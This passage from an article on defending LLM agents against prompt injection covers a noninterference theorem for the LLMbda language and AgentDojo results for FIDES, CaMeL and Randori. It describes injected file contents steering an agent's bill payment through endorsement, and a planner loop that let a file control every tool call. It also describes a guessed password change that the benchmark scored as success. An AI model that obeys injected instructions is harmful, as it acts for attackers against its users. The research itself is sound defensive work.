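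If every run finishes, P and Q must be identical, which is ordinary noninterference. Otherwise, their total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, is at most the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.1 in the example. The page can therefore influence trusted results only through whether the program finishes.

The proof uses a second version of the language, which skips a computation as soon as its label rises above m and substitutes an empty value. This version never uses the data that differ, so it gives the same probabilities for both inputs. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the original does. Its probabilities are therefore at least as large as both P and Q, and they add up to at most 1. The researchers checked the proof in Lean and also used Lean to write the program that calls the model.

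The theorem holds even if the model obeys every instruction an attacker gives it. It assumes that the probability of a reply depends only on the conversation the program sends, which would be false if the provider carried memories from one conversation to another. The theorem also treats all data sources as part of the program, so someone has to label the results of real tools correctly. It does not cover timing.

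LLMbda also lets a program endorse an untrusted value, which marks it as trusted. Endorsement gives up the trust guarantee for that value, but by a second theorem it can't weaken the secrecy guarantee. The developer decides which part of a label is protected from changes by endorsement. A logger could presumably put the list of sources in the protected part, so that an endorsed package name could pass the policy check while the log still listed the web page as one of its sources.

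### How many tasks agents lose

Costa and colleagues measured how much this protection reduces task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them. The last column is the plain average of the four suites.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
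| Basic planner, policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With policies, no attack got a planner to do anything the policies forbid. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Hiding values lets FIDES complete some of the tasks that policies stop the basic planner from completing, but an agent with FIDES still completes far fewer tasks than one without protection.

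Some of the loss comes from the model's mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes mixed up variable names or made a needless call that brought untrusted data into the conversation. When both planners ran with policies, the lead of FIDES over the basic planner rose from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1, a reasoning model also from 2024. In the travel suite, FIDES reached 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

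In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The evidence was in a transaction's subject line, which FIDES had hidden from the model. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password, and the benchmark counted this as a success. The record would correctly show that the subject line had no influence and that the agent had guessed.

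Garby and colleagues tested newer models in 2026. They reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda. The table again shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks:

| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policies | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, policies | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Randori, policies | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori, policies, no endorsement | not tested | 54.2 |

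Even with newer models, CaMeL's policies evidently still reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The 95% confidence intervals are about 20 points or more in each direction, so the differences between Randori and CaMeL without policies are weak evidence that either performs better. Slack tasks show a similar loss. Garby and colleagues cite a test of TypeGuard, which type-checks programs that agents write, where policies reduced the number of completed tasks from 15 to 8 out of 21. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

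To keep retries from causing leaks, Randori has the planner test its program on artificial data and correct it until it works, before the agent runs it on the real data. Error messages during testing therefore contain nothing from the outside world. The planner can also endorse values in its program before the agent has read anything untrusted, which allows some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so its lead over CaMeL with policies is not entirely due to better design.

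Attacks succeeded in two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner had endorsed the file because the user wanted the agent to follow it. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the policy blocked the attack.

They also divided the 144 pairs of a task and an attack by what could stop the attack. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file access that the planner's program would not normally contain, so separating the planner from untrusted text should have been enough to stop it. CaMeL without policies still failed twice in this group. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a loop that turned each instruction into a tool call. The file therefore controlled everything the agent did, even though the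 planner never received it. An investigator who checked only the label on the planner's call would have cleared that call.

Some of these losses are deliberate. Willison quotes a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose design patterns make agents more secure by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. Coding agents would probably lose more than the agents in AgentDojo, because so much of their work is data dependent. Suppose the test still fails after the agent installs datefix. The planner needs the test output to choose the next step, and the code in datefix may have written part of that output. If FIDES reveals that output to the planner, every later choice of tool carries the labels of the package and the web page that named it.
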